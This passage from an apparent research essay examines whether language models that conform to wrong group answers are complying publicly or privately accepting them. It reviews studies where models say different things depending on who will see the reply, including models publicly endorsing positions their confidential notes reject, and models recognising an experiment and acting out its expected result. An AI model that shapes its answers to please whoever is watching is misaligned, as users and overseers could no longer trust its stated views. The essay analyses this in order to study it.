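Anonymity is especially useful because it allows a simple calculation. Let E be the rate of false answers. E(alone) is the rate when the model sees only the question, E(unseen) the rate when it has read the group's answers but the group will never see its reply, and E(seen) the rate when the group will see it. Then:

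- E(seen) − E(unseen) is the audience effect.
- E(unseen) − E(alone) is what remains in private.

*Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) made a similar calculation for people. Each of 21 women judged shades of grey on a scale from 1 to 99 alongside three accomplices, who were often wrong by about 15 points. She typed some answers privately and said others aloud. The accomplices' errors moved the women's typed answers an average of 1.53 points towards the accomplices' answers, and their spoken answers 4.33 points, compared with trials on which the accomplices were right. The researchers attributed the 1.53 points to acceptance and the additional 2.80 to compliance, although the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

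Suppose a researcher runs each version of the sound question 100 times (all numbers here are invented). The model gives the false answer, that sound can cross a vacuum, in 2 runs when it is alone, 35 when the group won't see its reply, and 61 when the group will. The audience effect is 61 − 35 = 26 percentage points, and the other 35 − 2 = 33 points of the increase occur even when the reply is private. With only 100 runs per version, chance alone makes the audience effect uncertain by about 13 points in either direction.

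The two parts always add up to the total increase of 59 points, because E(unseen) cancels out, but the forces behind them may overlap. Suppose the model privately holds the false answer in 35 percent of runs, and pressure to fit in would be enough to produce it in 40 percent of runs, whatever the model privately holds. Pressure can add false answers only in the 65 percent of runs where the model would otherwise have told the truth. The audience effect is therefore 40 percent of 65, or 26 points, rather than 40.

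The two parts also don't correspond exactly to compliance and acceptance. The 33 points that remain in private could include copying, role adoption or an attempt to please the researcher. The audience effect may also be misleading, because a model told that the group will see its reply might treat the exercise as a joint task that needs a single answer. The model might also become more careful in some runs and more agreeable in others, and these changes could cancel out to give an audience effect of zero.

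A private answer can exaggerate disagreement. Sowden and colleagues cite an argument by Abrams and others that someone who answers privately while everyone else answers aloud may feel like an outsider and deliberately move their answer away from the group's. If a model did something similar, E(unseen) would be too low, making the audience effect look larger and the private part smaller.

The same calculation helps with dissenters and majority size, which affect both evidence and pressure, as long as the researcher varies them in both the seen and unseen conditions. Sowden and colleagues estimated that compliance rose from 1.74 points with two accomplices to 2.80 with three. But their participants never typed an answer after hearing only two accomplices, so the researchers had to subtract the same private effect of 1.53 points in both cases. If two people are less persuasive than three, some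 of the increase may have been acceptance rather than compliance. The missing condition would be easy to add with a language model.

### Why a new session proves little

A delayed retest, as in Edelson and colleagues' experiment, can be strong evidence about people because they keep their memories and beliefs after they leave the laboratory. The obvious equivalent for a language model is to ask again in a new session.

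But a conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so a model, unlike a human subject, normally starts a new conversation with no memory of the experiment. It will then usually go back to saying that sound cannot cross a vacuum, whether the seven participants convinced it or it only pretended to agree with them. The researcher has therefore only measured E(alone) again.

If the model answers correctly in the new session, that still supports the view that the earlier falsehood came from the context. If it answers falsely, it may never have known the answer reliably. Neither result distinguishes compliance from acceptance.

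New sessions are more informative when experimenters have changed the weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained some models on 10,000 documents each, all written as though a particular false fact were true. That training carries over to every new session. When a chatbot saves notes from earlier conversations, a session that begins with those notes is not a fresh context, even if the chatbot's weights are unchanged.

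### Tests that stay inside the conversation

Better tests keep the seven answers in the context and change what the model has to do. In one of several examples from Sutradhar and Roger, the prompt states that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The researchers then ask for a travel itinerary that accounts for the capital's climate and altitude. They also ask which national capital in North America is the highest, and roughly how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is. To answer in line with the false fact, the model has to use it in a task or an inference, not just repeat it.

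For the false claim about sound, a researcher could describe two astronauts floating a kilometre apart in space and ask how long after one fires a flare gun the other would hear it, if at all. A model that has accepted the claim should give a number of seconds, while one that is merely complying should say "never", at least if the group won't see the reply. The choice between a siren and a lamp tests the same thing through an action.

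Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether the model cited the prompt as its source. A reply that begins "According to the provided facts" may mean the model is reasoning from a premise without endorsing it. Without further training, Qwen3-8B, the small model in their main experiments, almost always cited the source when it went along with a false fact. But a model that doesn't cite the source may not believe the fact either. They later rewarded a model for leaving the source out, and they warn that this could have changed what it mentioned without changing what it believed.

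Passing the indirect tests does not prove that a model believes a falsehood. In *Believe It or Not*, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters read false facts in its prompt and used them in practical tasks and in inferences several steps removed. But it often abandoned the false facts when told to answer from first principles or when another model argued against them. The researchers concluded that the prompt had not changed the model's underlying belief.

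That conclusion would be less secure if the false claim came from other people, because someone who sincerely trusted seven strangers about sound should change their mind when they hear a good argument. Some challenges also create new social pressure. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's tests, the user says that authoritative references state the opposite and tells the model to correct itself. A compliant model might agree with the user instead of the group. Asking the model to work out the physics without hinting at the answer would be better, although this could also correct a sincere mistake.

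A confidential channel tests more directly whether the audience matters. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a confidential reply and a public one at each turn of a debate. They wrote both from the same public history, and only the public reply was added to it. The confidential reply is another answer written for a different audience, and the researchers stress that it does not give privileged access to the model's beliefs.

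### What else a sentence about privacy can change

That different audience may be the researcher or the user, whose approval could influence the model more than the group's. Lin notes that training on human ratings can reward agreement. Because the raters read the answers they scored, a habit of agreeing learned from them would probably extend to confidential replies. The habit would then add to the effect that remains in private, and could be mistaken for acceptance.

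A model also has no reputation or friendships to protect. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou argue that social pressure has no meaningful equivalent in language models. Lin makes the related point that a model given a prompt such as "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" may agree without any need to belong, because similar phrases often precede agreement in its training data. An audience effect would still be real and possibly important behaviour, but it wouldn't show that the model feared embarrassment.

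People often use confidential notes to express doubts, so a model writing in a confidential channel might express doubts simply because they suit that kind of text. Researchers can check this by using the same channel when there is no pressure to agree. When Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues did so, the targeted model's public and confidential decisions differed only about 3 percent of the time, so the promise of confidentiality did not produce much disagreement by itself in their experiment.

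A model may also recognise the experiment and act out the result it has read about. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave three open models a text version of Asch's line task, in which scripted participants all chose the wrong line. When the prompt called it a routine group task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed them. When the prompt called it a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, the model followed them 83.3 percent of the time. Naming the experiment also raised this model's rate from 0 to 39.2 percent when the task used strings of invented symbols instead of lines. The two Llama models stayed below 1 percent whether or not the prompt named the experiment. But when the prompt named it and also described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, the smaller Llama followed the majority on the line task 10 percent of the time and the larger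 one 46.2 percent.

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it sometimes stated the correct answer and then overrode it. This looks like compliance, but the group was the same whether or not the prompt named the experiment. The model may have been playing the part of an Asch subject, or it may have taken the word "conformity" as an instruction, a possibility Bose also raises. Showing that a model knows the truth while giving a false answer therefore doesn't establish that it is responding to an audience.

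Many studies are open to this problem. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 social simulations with language models, showed the studies' instructions to six recent models and asked them to infer the purpose. The models were right in 65.2 percent of cases. More than half of the models failed to infer the purpose in only 15.6 percent of the studies on conformity and peer influence. However, a model that can identify an experiment when asked will not necessarily behave differently in it. Naming the experiment did not by itself make Bose's Llama models conform.

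Another difficulty is that models fill in background that the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and varied the price of a product. At higher prices, the model assumed that the shopper had paid more last time and that a competing product cost more. As the price increased, simulated demand rose and then fell, whereas demand in a survey of nearly 1,000 people only fell. Similarly, the words "secret ballot" might lead a model to assume that the question is controversial or that the group punishes dissent.

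Researchers could describe the background in more detail, but Gui and Toubia found that this gave the added details too much weight. They instead told the model how the experiment was designed, which made its predictions of human behaviour more accurate. In a conformity study, however, this might encourage the kind of performance that Bose observed. Researchers could compromise by telling the model that a coin toss decided whether the group would see the answer. The model would then have no reason to connect privacy with the topic or the people, and the prompt wouldn't have to mention conformity.

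### Controls that narrow the explanation

One basic control is to word the same condition in several ways. Lin describes a study in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. An audience effect that appears with only one wording is therefore weak evidence. Running that wording a thousand times doesn't solve the problem because, as Lin points out, repeated answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a thousand independent people. It would be better to use perhaps ten wordings and vary the order of the answer options.

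Replacing a statement in the prompt with an irrelevant sentence can show which statement affects the model's answers. In the invented example, the model gave 61 false answers when the prompt said the group would see its reply and 35 when it said the group would not. Suppose the researcher replaces the statement about who will see the reply with "The other participants are using blue pens." If the model then gives about 60 false answers, the promise of privacy accounts for most of the difference. If it gives about 36, the statement that the group will see the reply accounts for most of it. Either result could reflect compliance, but in the first case the researcher should check whether the promise of privacy invites disagreement, and in the second, whether the model treats the statement about the group as an instruction to coordinate.

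The researcher can also change who will see the answer. *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes* reports that people were more likely to shift their preferences towards those of a higher-ranking partner, rather than a lower-ranking one, when their answers were public. For a model, a useful comparison is an audience with no reason to care about the answer, such as botanists in another building working on a different question. If the model gives as many false answers to the botanists as to the seven participants, a desire for the group's approval is unlikely to be the reason.

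Finally, the prompt can give an ordinary reason for privacy. Sowden and colleagues told their participants that the study was about how preparing to speak or type affects perception, so typing an answer did not seem related to secrecy. A prompt might say that odd-numbered participants post their answers in a shared chat while even-numbered participants fill in a form that only the software reads. Participant 8's answer would then be private, and reversing the rule would make it public. To check that the model has applied the rule correctly, the researcher can ask it, in a separate copy of the conversation, who will see its answer.

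## Experiments that tell a model who will see its answer

Two experiments published in 2026 changed who would see a model's answer and kept most of the situation the same. Bito and colleagues made a ballot either named or secret, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues collected a public and a confidential answer at every turn of a debate. Many of the models answered differently depending on the audience. But they were deciding which fruit to display or whether a colleague deserved promotion, questions with no factually correct answer. Studies that come closer to testing audiences and facts together found rather different results.

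### A named ballot and a secret one

In Bito and colleagues' experiment, each model played "agent_00", one of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave it a "current private preference" for one fruit and reported that the colleagues it had asked informally all preferred the other. The named version included a sentence stating that the whole group would see the model's name and vote, and the secret version replaced it with one stating that nobody else would learn its vote. The model replied with only its vote. The researchers ran each version 120 times and averaged over prompts with the fruits swapped, so that a general preference for either fruit could not affect the result.

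Three more comparisons varied the stakes or what the colleagues knew. The table shows whether each change made a model vote with its colleagues more often.

| Model | Ballot is named, not secret | Vote counts in a performance review | Colleagues are lasting teammates | Colleagues have inspected the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
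| Gemini 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | No | Yes, strongly | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes, to 100% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | No | No | No |

GPT-5.1 voted much the same way whether its ballot was named or anonymous, but it conformed much more when told that its vote would count in a performance review. An audience that could reward or punish the model seems to have affected its votes more than one that could only observe. The votes are consistent with the model assuming that reviewers like agreement.

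Llama 3.1 70B already voted with its colleagues every time when the ballot was named, so neither the promise of a lasting relationship nor a performance review could raise the rate. Yet the model conformed more when it was told there would be a review than when it was told there would not. If both comparisons used the same number of colleagues, this difference must arise because ruling out a review made the model more independent.

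The 120 runs give less certainty than 120 independent observations would. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 ran at temperature zero, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so repeating the same prompt 120 times is close to counting one observation 120 times. The experiment also used only one main wording for each condition.

Five of the six models also followed their colleagues more when the colleagues had inspected the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. This is informational influence, and it appeared in all four models that responded to the named ballot. Identifying which influence is at work therefore requires comparing conditions, not just measuring how often a model conforms.

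In a further test, the prompt included a record of past meetings in which large majorities had backed the proposals of a speaker called agent_57. Four of the six models then adopted agent_57's choice of fruit more often than the choice of someone absent from the record. Three models were also more likely to follow a stranger who wore a green shirt like agent_57's, while one was less likely to and two never did. The first result could reflect deference to a popular colleague, or a reasonable guess that someone whose proposals keep winning has good judgment. Neither readily explains the second, because the shirt gave no information about which fruit to choose and the stranger had no special power to reward anyone. The likeliest explanation may be that the record linked green shirts with agreement and the models continued the pattern.

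None of the votes was a falsehood, and a changed vote need not misrepresent anything the voter believes. Someone who slightly prefers apples can vote for bananas because four colleagues would enjoy them. That reason would apply equally to a secret ballot, so it does not explain the audience effect. The prompt also supplied the model's original preference and labelled it "private", which hinted that a public choice might differ. Nobody knows whether the same four models would deny a fact, such as that sound needs a medium, because their names were on the ballots.

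### Two directions inside the voting model

Bito and colleagues also looked for the two kinds of influence in the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded the states at every layer just before the model began its reply. At each layer, they then calculated two difference vectors, which are lists of numbers showing how a change in the prompt moved the internal state:

- normative vector = state with the named ballot − state with the secret ballot
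- informational vector = state with informed colleagues − state with uninformed colleagues

They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The similarity was below zero up to about layer 25. It rose quickly in the last five layers, which the researchers attribute to both cases sharing the final steps of producing an answer. They suggest that normative and informational conformity may produce the same behavior through different mechanisms.

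The vectors do not establish this, because each one compares two prompts rather than two kinds of behaviour. One pair of prompts differs in a sentence about ballots, and the other in a sentence about wall colour and lighting. Sentences on such different subjects should shift a model's internal states in different directions even if neither affects its vote. The sentences also appear in different places, one in the opening instructions and the other just before the colleagues' opinions.

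A stronger test would keep the prompt fixed and compare runs in which the model conformed with runs in which it did not. Bito and colleagues describe this kind of subtraction when they introduce the method, but in their calculation they compared prompts with and without the added sentence. Llama 3.1 70B would be a poor choice for the stronger test because it always conformed with a named ballot, leaving no nonconforming runs for comparison.

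Researchers could instead add the normative vector to the model's internal states while it answers an unrelated question. If the vector captures social pressure, it should make the model agree with other participants even when the prompt mentions no ballot, while a vector made from a sentence about blue pens should not.

### A public answer and an off-the-record one

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues built richer situations, in which two copies of the same model discussed whether to promote an employee, endorse a climate bill or submit an academic manuscript. Each copy had a role that inclined it toward one side. For example, one copy's responsibilities gave it reasons for caution, while the other's gave it reasons to act. Neither copy was instructed to persuade the other, agree or reach a consensus.

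The researchers then changed what the first participant had at stake. In two conditions, it could gain by visibly agreeing with the second participant or lose by visibly disagreeing, because of either a past event or an expected future one. For instance, a junior researcher might depend on the senior colleague for an upcoming grant. In two other conditions, the past or future event gave the first participant more reason to stick to its role. The fifth condition included no such event. Ten models, three decisions, five conditions and five repeats made 750 debates of five rounds each.

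At each turn, the model gave an off-the-record answer and a public one, each with a survey. The off-the-record answers were kept out of the conversation, so they were not part of the model's input on later turns. The table gives the percentage of the first participant's turns on which its off-the-record and public decisions differed.

| Model | Nothing added | Past event favours agreement | Future event favours agreement |
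|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| Grok 4 | 0.0 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| GLM-5 | 5.4 | 82.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0 | 37.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

Averaged over the models, the two decisions differed on 2.8 percent of turns with nothing added and 39.9 percent when agreement was advantageous. Extra background alone did not have this effect, since the first participant's decisions differed on only 0.5 percent of turns when the added event supported its role. The second participant had no special reason to give way, and its decisions differed on 0.6 percent of turns even in the debates where the first participant was under pressure.

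A difference between the public and off-the-record answers does not show which one changed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was clearly the public one. With nothing added, the model never agreed with the other participant, either publicly or off the record. When a past event favoured agreement, it agreed publicly on 98.7 percent of turns and off the record on only 6.7 percent.

When a future event favoured agreement, GPT-5.4 agreed on every public turn and a third of the confidential ones. It agreed on none of either when nothing was added. The audience effect was therefore about 67 percentage points, and the other 33 points of the increase also appeared in private. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed on a third of turns in both channels in that condition, and its public and confidential decisions never differed, so counting only the differences would miss its shift towards agreement.

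DeepSeek V3.2's results show another risk of relying on the differences alone. When a future event favoured agreement, the model's confidential answers matched the other participant's public position on 26.7 percent of turns, while its public answers matched on only 10.7 percent. If the model were complying publicly, its public answers should have matched more often than its confidential ones. Either the model was more willing to agree in confidence, or the other participant sometimes changed sides.

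The explanations given with the decisions also changed, but less completely. The researchers removed the decision labels and used a separate program to judge whether the public and confidential explanations contradicted each other. Contradictions rose from 2.1 percent of pairs with nothing added to 19.4 percent when agreement was advantageous. Most pairs were still compatible. A person can mention the same strengths and weaknesses of a candidate in both explanations and still reach opposite verdicts.

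In some confidential answers, models wrote that they had been under pressure, citing career risk, access to funding or a debt to a sponsor. In the promotion debate, one model wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still found the evidence for promotion insufficient. This reads like public compliance, but the prompt had already given the model the sponsor and the consequences to cite as reasons. Such statements also did not appear for every model or in every debate.

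### Whether the confidential answer is a belief

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues think that comparing the models' public and off-the-record answers shows that visibility changes what a model expresses, but not which expression is more authentic. They do not treat the off-the-record answers as the models' beliefs.

Their own results give some reason to be less cautious. In the control conditions, confidentiality alone rarely changed a decision. For several models, the confidential decision also stayed close to the one the model gave without pressure, while the public decision changed with the incentives. It is therefore natural to trust the confidential decision.

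But the stable position came with the role. A model playing a cautious reviewer opposed promotion because the prompt had given the reviewer reasons to, and it might have supported promotion in the other role. The confidential answer may therefore show only what the character thinks, not what the model would say as itself. The researchers could have compared the confidential answer with what the model says outside the scene if the question had been about a plain fact, but this promotion exists only in the prompt.

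The experiment could also have tested whether the confidential position guided anything else. By the working definition of belief in the first section, a model that believes the evidence for promotion is weak should act accordingly when the decision is its own, such as a binding vote that no colleague would learn about or a choice between two employees for a difficult project. The model wrote a statement and answered a survey with each audience in turn, but never had to act on its confidential view. The refusal to call that view a belief is therefore justified, though the steady off-the-record answers make it more plausible that some models kept track of two positions at once.

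### When the question has a right answer

Three recent studies used questions with correct answers, and each compared something labeled "private" with something public. The studies used the word "private" differently, and only one told the models who would see the answer.

In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 480 workplace cases, such as whether to approve a transaction under financial rules. Each model could proceed, block the action or send the case for review. It answered first on its own and then after reading vague comments that made a wrong choice seem popular. Accuracy fell for every model, with drops ranging from 12.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 47.8 for the small Qwen 2.5 7B.

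However, the "private" answers in that study were given before the comments. The fall in accuracy therefore combines the effect of the audience with the effect of the comments themselves, and corresponds to E(seen) − E(alone) in the earlier calculation. Separating the two effects would require an answer given after the comments but hidden from the group.

In another condition, Sheshanarayana and colleagues showed the models the decisions that the other participants had made before the comments. This corrected between 62 percent (Llama 3.1 8B) and all (Mistral Small 24B) of the errors that the comments had caused. The models may have gone along with the comments because they misjudged what the others thought. But the revealed decisions were mostly right, so a model could also recover by following the new majority.

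In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a model discuss an obscure fact, such as a painter's birthplace, for 16 rounds. They instructed up to three of the copies to keep asserting a particular wrong answer. After each round of messages, they privately asked each of the other copies the question directly and did not show its reply to the group. They used six models and 143 questions.

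Participants endorsed the falsehood less often in public than they gave it in private, the opposite of public compliance. With three participants pushing the falsehood, the others gave it in 51.6 percent of their private answers but endorsed it in 19.7 percent of their public messages. When a participant's private answer was true, it publicly endorsed the falsehood 2.3 percent of the time. In one discussion, a model's private answer was that the painter Jan van de Cappelle came from Orchies, but its chat message only raised the question of why so many people had heard it was Amsterdam, the correct answer.

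This may be because the private question asked for an answer based on the model's knowledge and "what was discussed", which the model might have taken as a request to summarize the chat. Huang and colleagues therefore returned to a sample of the saved conversations, asked the model what it believed, and told it that it was free to disagree. Of the previously false answers, 86.4 percent stayed false and 9.1 percent became true. Hiding which messages the model had written made no difference, so the model was not just being consistent with its own earlier statements.

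These findings are strong evidence against the idea that models always know the truth and hide it from the group. But they do not measure an audience effect, because the private question never told the model that the others would not see its reply. A model that was conforming to the group therefore had no stated reason to answer differently. Some of the gap may also come from the format, since a chat message can change the subject or ask a question, while the private question called for a one-sentence answer. The researchers also note that their automated judge may have missed implicit endorsements.

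The falsehood began with a minority, three of the ten participants, although others later joined them. Huang and colleagues compare their result with research on people, in which minorities tend to change private judgments more than public behaviour. A lone model facing seven people who all give the same wrong answer might behave differently.

### A hiring panel with a promise of privacy

The closest match to the missing combination of facts and audiences is an experiment in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In its main task, five copies of a model formed a hiring panel. Each read a shared briefing and some private notes, in which every point favoured one of two candidates and all points were equally important. The better candidate was the one with more points once the panel combined its notes, but the shared briefing favoured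 the other. In each of three rounds, a panellist published a recommendation and could reveal one note.

In a separate request, the researchers asked the panellist the same question but promised that the reply was "never shown to anyone on the panel". Both requests included the same evidence and recommendations from the other panellists. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-4o mini and several newer ones that reason before they answer.

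They looked at the turns on which a panellist's previous private answer had differed from the majority's. Let c be the share of these turns on which it publicly gave the majority's answer. Among those, let a be the share on which its new private answer had moved to the majority's side too. Then:

- c × (1 − a) is the share with public agreement and private disagreement.
- c × a is the share with agreement in both.

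If c were 0.6 and a were 0.75 (invented numbers), the panellist would agree only publicly on 15 percent of these turns and both publicly and privately on 45 percent. Mansuri and colleagues call c the withholding rate, but c can be high even when the private answer also changed in most of the cases it counts.

The reasoning models sided with the majority against their earlier private answer less often than GPT-4o mini did, but when they did, their private answer usually changed too. Switching their reasoning off made their private answers more independent. In a follow-up, the researchers made the models publish their private answers, which improved the panel's decisions only for GPT-4o mini. The other three models tested, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave much the same answer in public and in private.

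One set of instructions said that the team valued agreement and told panellists, "you are evaluated on team cohesion as well as on correctness." These instructions produced more public agreement with the majority than instructions that asked for honesty. So the effect of having a stake in being accepted, which Bito and colleagues found with a performance review, can extend to questions with a correct answer. However, these instructions also told the model outright to defer to the group unless it was certain.

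The distinction between the two kinds of agreement matters for what happens to a group. Mansuri and colleagues modelled a panel that starts with almost everyone wrong and asked when a small correct minority would grow. Open disagreement helps, because it prompts others to reconsider. Let g be the net rate at which it moves them towards the truth. The correct minority grows when

(1 − c) × g > c × a,

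which means that c must be below g ÷ (g + a). With g at 0.2 and a at 0.5, the limit is about 0.29. If a is zero, the limit is 1, so a group in which people only pretend to agree can still recover as long as someone occasionally speaks up. Their private answers are intact. A group whose members have accepted the error has much less to recover from.

Two features of the design make the hiring result harder to apply to a question like whether sound crosses a vacuum. First, the model did not know the answer beforehand. The other panellists had notes it had not seen, so their recommendations were real evidence, and changing its private answer could be good reasoning. Second, the request for a public recommendation also included a line marked "PRIVATE" for the model's genuine view. The researchers discarded that line and used the separate private answer, but asking for a genuine view alongside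 one for the panel suggests that the two might differ.

A decisive experiment would start with facts that a model reliably gets right on its own, show it several people who all give the same wrong answer, and randomly assign whether those people will see its reply. The question and the form of the reply would stay the same. If about half the answers were false, measuring the audience effect to within 3 percentage points would take about 2,100 answers in each condition, preferably spread over hundreds of facts. None of these studies does all of this. Their results suggest that such an experiment might find a small audience effect in many newer models, and that much of the error might remain when replies are private.

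### Compliance, or a convincing office scene

An audience effect, in which a model's answer depends on who will see it, is good evidence for the public half of compliance. The private half needs evidence that the model believes the answer it gives confidentially. A convincing confidential answer isn't enough, because a model can write one for a character in an office drama without believing it.

Novels, advice columns and management books often describe employees who praise the boss's plan in a meeting and complain about it afterwards. A model trained on such texts could write both parts of the scene. If a prompt describes a junior employee, a powerful sponsor and a public meeting, the likely continuation is agreement, whereas a confidential note from the same employee would likely express doubt and mention career risk. The model could produce both without wanting the sponsor's approval or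 having its own view of the promotion.

If confidentiality and a career threat together led the model to follow a familiar plot, that would produce nearly all the results that Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues observed. The employee's two answers would agree when the story contained no conflict, because the employee would have nothing to confess. They would differ when disagreeing threatened the employee's career. The second participant would stay consistent, because a person with power over a colleague has little reason to hide an opinion from them. The near-zero results in the control conditions therefore cannot rule out this explanation.

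According to the table in the first section, a model that has adopted a role should give the same false answer in private. That holds for a simple role, such as an agreeable member of a group. But a model playing a role with a private side, such as the ambitious employee, would change its answer depending on who will see it. Researchers who see this audience effect therefore cannot rule out role adoption unless they know which role the model might be playing.

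In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) tried to distinguish conformity from following instructions. Groups of 20 copies of a model discussed policies such as a return to the office. The prompt told 16 of them that they privately opposed the policy, that most people seemed to support it and that they should share their thoughts "while fitting in". Across eight models, between 64 and 94 percent of these opponents failed to express opposition in public. When YS removed the statement about what others thought and the instruction to fit in, the range was 52 to 92 percent. YS concluded that the conformity arose from the interaction, not the instructions.

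The instructions clearly mattered for some models. With the shorter prompt, the rate for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 92.1 to 52.4 percent, while Kimi K2.7 fell only from 93.7 to 91.6 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 79.0 to 89.3 percent. But even the shorter prompt kept a label saying "your private belief" and a description of the policy's backers written to make dissent socially risky, which are enough to suggest a conflict between private belief and social pressure. The measure also counted a neutral remark as conformity, so a participant who politely avoided the subject was counted the same as one who praised the policy.

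Giving the model a different character but the same audience would test more directly whether it is playing a role. Suppose the first participant is a famously blunt auditor who depends on the same sponsor. If the model is avoiding a penalty, the threat should still make its public answers more agreeable. If it is playing a familiar character, the auditor should object in public. Another experiment could remove the characters and ask the model, as itself, about a plain fact, telling it only whether a group of users will read the reply. If the audience still changed its answers, that effect would be much harder to attribute to role-play.

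If an AI system negotiating for a company publicly endorses a plan that its confidential notes reject, the company has a problem whether or not the system was playing a part, but the explanation affects what might fix it. Rewriting the role could be enough if the model is performing a scene, whereas a general habit of pleasing whoever is watching would carry over to the new role. In the same debates, the figure was 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 92 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the choice of model can matter at least as much as the script.

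## Experiments with unanimous peers, dissenters and stakes

Experiments that copy Asch more closely usually leave out the audience. Researchers show a model several people's wrong answers and vary who the people are, how many of them agree and how hard the question is. Zhu and colleagues ran one of the earliest such tests, with up to nine invented participants answering before the model. Conformity generally rose with group size, and the models yielded mostly on questions where they had been less confident alone. For Llama 3 8B, the correlation between accuracy and conformity across 57 academic subjects was −0.78. Soon afterwards, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested larger models with six peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models abandoned between 10 percent (Llama 3.1 405B) and 40 percent (Gemma 2 27B) of the answers they had got right alone.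 When the peers had answered earlier questions correctly, GPT-4o adopted their wrong answers more often (38 percent instead of 24), as one would expect if it treated their record as a sign that they were reliable, but Gemma 2 adopted them less often.

These experiments can show whether models yield when other people's answers are good evidence, as we would expect from private acceptance. They cannot measure an audience effect, because the prompts never change who will see the answer.

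### Six current models and a missing word

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou made the most detailed measurements on current models in October 2026. They used ten fill-in-the-blank sentences, including one about hikers who keep climbing because of stories about the view at the top. They asked each question 100 times to measure how a group changed the probability of each answer, whereas most conformity studies ask hundreds of questions once each.

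The researchers first let the model fill in the blank freely 100 times and noted every word it wrote at least five times. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never written, some close in meaning to its favourite word, some partly similar and some very different. The tested model then chose from four options, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 participants had all picked the same word. The group always picked whichever of the two compared words the model chose less often alone.

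With ten participants, the model's own words gained an average of 49 percentage points against its favourite. Words it had never written gained 30 points if their meaning was close to the favourite's, 24 if it was partly similar, and none if it was very different. Much of the effect appeared with only a few participants. A single participant produced a 22-point shift towards one of the model's own words, and the average shifts changed by less than 3 points between five participants and ten.

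For the hikers' view, GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" when alone, but did so in 9 of 100 trials after one participant had chosen "spectacular" and in 99 after two had. It never chose "obstructed", even when ten participants did. With ten participants, the average shift towards a model's own words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One model moved away from the group in a sentence about a gallery with hardly any visitors. It chose "deserted" over "empty" 43 percent of the time when alone, but only 2 percent of the time after five participants had chosen "deserted".

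Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's results do not justify calling shifts towards words a model had never written "normative". These prompts differed from those for the model's own words only in the words themselves. Both had the same participants and did not mention anyone seeing the answer, so a wish for approval should have been equally strong in both. Such a wish is also not needed to explain why a model would accept "anxiety" instead of "dread" as the feeling of a student facing a trigonometry question. Both words fit, so a slight deference to other people could be enough to change the choice.

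The label "informational", for shifts towards the model's own words, has more support. Evidence should move a model easily between answers it finds plausible, and hardly at all towards one it finds absurd. But someone who agrees out of politeness may also be reluctant to say something absurd. A habit of copying could produce the same pattern if it multiplied the odds of a repeated word by a modest amount, because an absurd word would still be very unlikely.

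The group also shifted the models' choices between a word close to their favourite and one that was only partly similar, by an average of 43 points. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few participants could therefore lead a model far from its own answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

### When seven people should change a mind

Whether it is reasonable to yield depends on how strong the other answers are as evidence. Suppose a model is 99 percent sure that Rome is farther north than New York, which is true by about one degree of latitude. Seven participants then all say that New York is farther north. Suppose also that each of them is right 70 percent of the time on questions like this, and that they worked separately.

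Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, says:

odds after the answers = odds before × (chance of these answers if New York is right ÷ chance of them if Rome is right)

Each answer of "New York" is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, times as likely if New York really is farther north. Seven such answers multiply the odds by 2.33⁷, or about 377. The odds on New York rise from 1:99 to 377:99, a probability of 79 percent, so the model should change its belief.

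The model should keep its answer if it was initially more than about 99.7 percent sure. For a fact as settled as that sound cannot travel through a vacuum, the initial doubt might be one in a million, and seven such people would raise that doubt to only about 0.04 percent.

This calculation depends heavily on the participants having worked separately. Many people assume that New York is farther north because its winters are colder, so all seven may have made the same mistake, or six of them may have copied the first. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all the answers come from a single source, which is itself right 70 percent of the time. The seven answers then multiply the odds by

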